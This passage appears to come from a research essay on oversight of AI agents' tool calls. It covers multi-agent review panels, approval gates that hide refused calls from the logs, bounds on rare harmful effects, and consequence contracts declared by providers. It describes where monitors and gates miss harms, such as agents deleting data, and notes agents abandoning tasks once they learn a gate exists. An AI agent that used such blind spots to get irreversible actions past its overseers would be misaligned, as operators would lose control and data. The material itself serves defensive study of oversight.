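### Harm before the first correction

The most obvious objection is that an effect is recorded only after it has happened. He and Yu (2026) write in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that audit logs such as CloudTrail's do not prevent damage, and that by the time an operator learns a backup was deleted, the data is gone.

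Correcting a label from observed consequences comes too late for the first harmful call, and it can come too late for many more. If the observer detects each write with probability d, the tool makes 1/d writes on average up to and including the first one detected. That is about 1.1 writes for d = 0.9 and 10 for d = 0.1. Lag adds to the total. If the tool writes once a minute and its records take 90 minutes to arrive, it will make another 90 writes before anyone can react.

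He and Yu propose checking each change before it runs. A panel of AI agents with different models and roles reviews the request and the evidence behind it, and a separate gate carries out the change only if enough of them approve. The pair built 500 test scenarios based on cloud operations. On the unambiguous held-out scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewing agent. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds.

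A panel can stop an agent's bad decision on the first attempt, which a log can't do. But the panel can judge a request only by what it knows about the consequences. A reviewer who believed that Railway's 48-hour window covered deletions through the API might have approved such a deletion in March, thinking it was recoverable. Labels learned from past calls could give reviewers better information.

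The operator can also try each new tool on dummy data while its label is still "irreversible, outward", so that the first harmful call happens in a test. Sharing the results would protect other operators too. *MCPShield* suggests that users share evidence of changed server behaviour, and operators could share corrected labels in the same way. Each operator would still have to check whether its own settings and permissions match those under which the label was corrected.

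### Calls that approval rules keep out of the records

Refusing a call also prevents the observer from learning what the call would have done. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 calls to a database tool, and the approver allows 905 and refuses 95. The provider's log shows that 5 of the allowed calls (0.55%) deleted data. An operator might conclude that deletions are rare enough to drop the approval step.

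If the approver was good at spotting deletions, all 95 refused calls might have been deletions too. Without further information, the share of deletions among the requests could be anywhere from 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) to 100 in 1,000 (10%). More calls under the same approval rule won't narrow this range, because the approver will keep refusing the same kinds of call.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, study this problem for safety gates, which decide whether an agent's calls may run. They ask which levels of risk remain possible, given the existing logs, if an organisation changes the gate. The answer depends on how each logged run would go under the new rule:

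- If both rules would act the same throughout, the log shows the result.
- If the new rule would stop the run, the organisation has to state what a stop costs. The log can show what happened before it.
- If the agent would continue in a way that the log doesn't contain, the organisation needs similar logged cases, new runs or a range of possible values.

Lowering a tool's label allows calls that a person might previously have refused, and the existing log doesn't show what would happen after those calls. Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting logs under the most permissive gate that is still safe, because those logs can be used to judge stricter gates.

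Their main experiment used 7,200 logged runs of a coding agent in an isolated environment, with no calls blocked. They considered two gates that would refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. They would accept a gate only if the probability of harm was at most 0.25 and the agent still completed enough of its tasks.

| Probability of harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range from the log alone | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
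| Estimate after new runs | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Result in live tests | 0.288 | 0.165 |

The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because both ranges include 0.25. The researchers then restored the saved state just before each blocked call and ran only the rest of the episode. The new estimates led them to reject gate 1 and accept gate 2, which matched the live test results. With the log already available, this took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide on both gates, though they calculated the size of that test afterwards.

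For a gate that stops runs altogether, 300 further runs showed that harm was at most 0.064 when the log recorded the harm at each step. Without that field, the upper limit rose to 0.159, because nobody could tell whether the harm came before or after the stop. A file of observed tool calls should likewise record the time of each effect, approval and refusal.

Running the refused calls in a test account with dummy data is the equivalent, for consequence labels, of restoring a saved state. Alternatively, the operator can lower the label only for argument patterns that the approver always allowed, since the log covers those. Both methods assume that the agent won't change its requests once the approval step is gone. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, telling the agent about a gate made it abandon more tasks than expected from the earlier logs.

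These experiments used one family of models in two test environments and did not involve providers' logs or consequence labels. The reasoning about missing cases still applies, but the savings may differ elsewhere.

### Rare effects

An effect that occurs once in 10,000 calls has a 3% chance of occurring in the first 300. Babu and Iyer warn that records of real use may be sparse, biased towards common workflows or missing rare but important behaviour.

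Ordinary use can leave many functions uncalled. In Kovalenko and Redchych's data, the reference solutions to the tasks used only 81 of the 128 functions, so the pair needed other calls to learn what the remaining 47 did. A real tool may also have branches that ordinary use misses, such as one that removes old records at the end of the year.

The 3/(Nd) bound shows how much risk remains, but the operator has to weigh that risk against the possible damage. At 1,000 calls a month, a write rate of 0.1% means an average of one unapproved write a month. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a wrong phone number, but not if it is the loss of a production database.

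An operator shouldn't lower a tool's label based on records alone if the tool's code or the provider's documentation describes a path to an irreversible effect. The operator should first test that path or block it with a narrower credential.

### Declarations from providers

Providers know their own software, so they could declare what each operation does. A correct declaration would cover rare effects and apply from the first call. Trofimov and Novikov argue for contracts that state, for example, whether a caller can safely repeat an operation, how to check whether it took effect and how to undo it. A contract should also distinguish established properties from those that are assumed or unknown.

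Some problems need the provider's help. If an agent loses the reply to a payment and has to decide now whether to pay again, an audit log that arrives an hour later is no use. Trofimov and Novikov show that MCP's four annotations can't fully express any of the eight capabilities they consider necessary. The protocol's experimental "tasks" feature lets a caller check the status of a long operation but not undo it.

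Declarations can still be wrong, and the pair explicitly exclude from their model tools that someone wrongly declares reversible. Provider records can expose that error, and the declaration gives the observer a specific claim to test.

For example, before the PocketOS incident, an operator could have deleted a volume of dummy data through Railway's API and found that the documented recovery window didn't apply. The label should then have stayed at "irreversible", despite the documentation.
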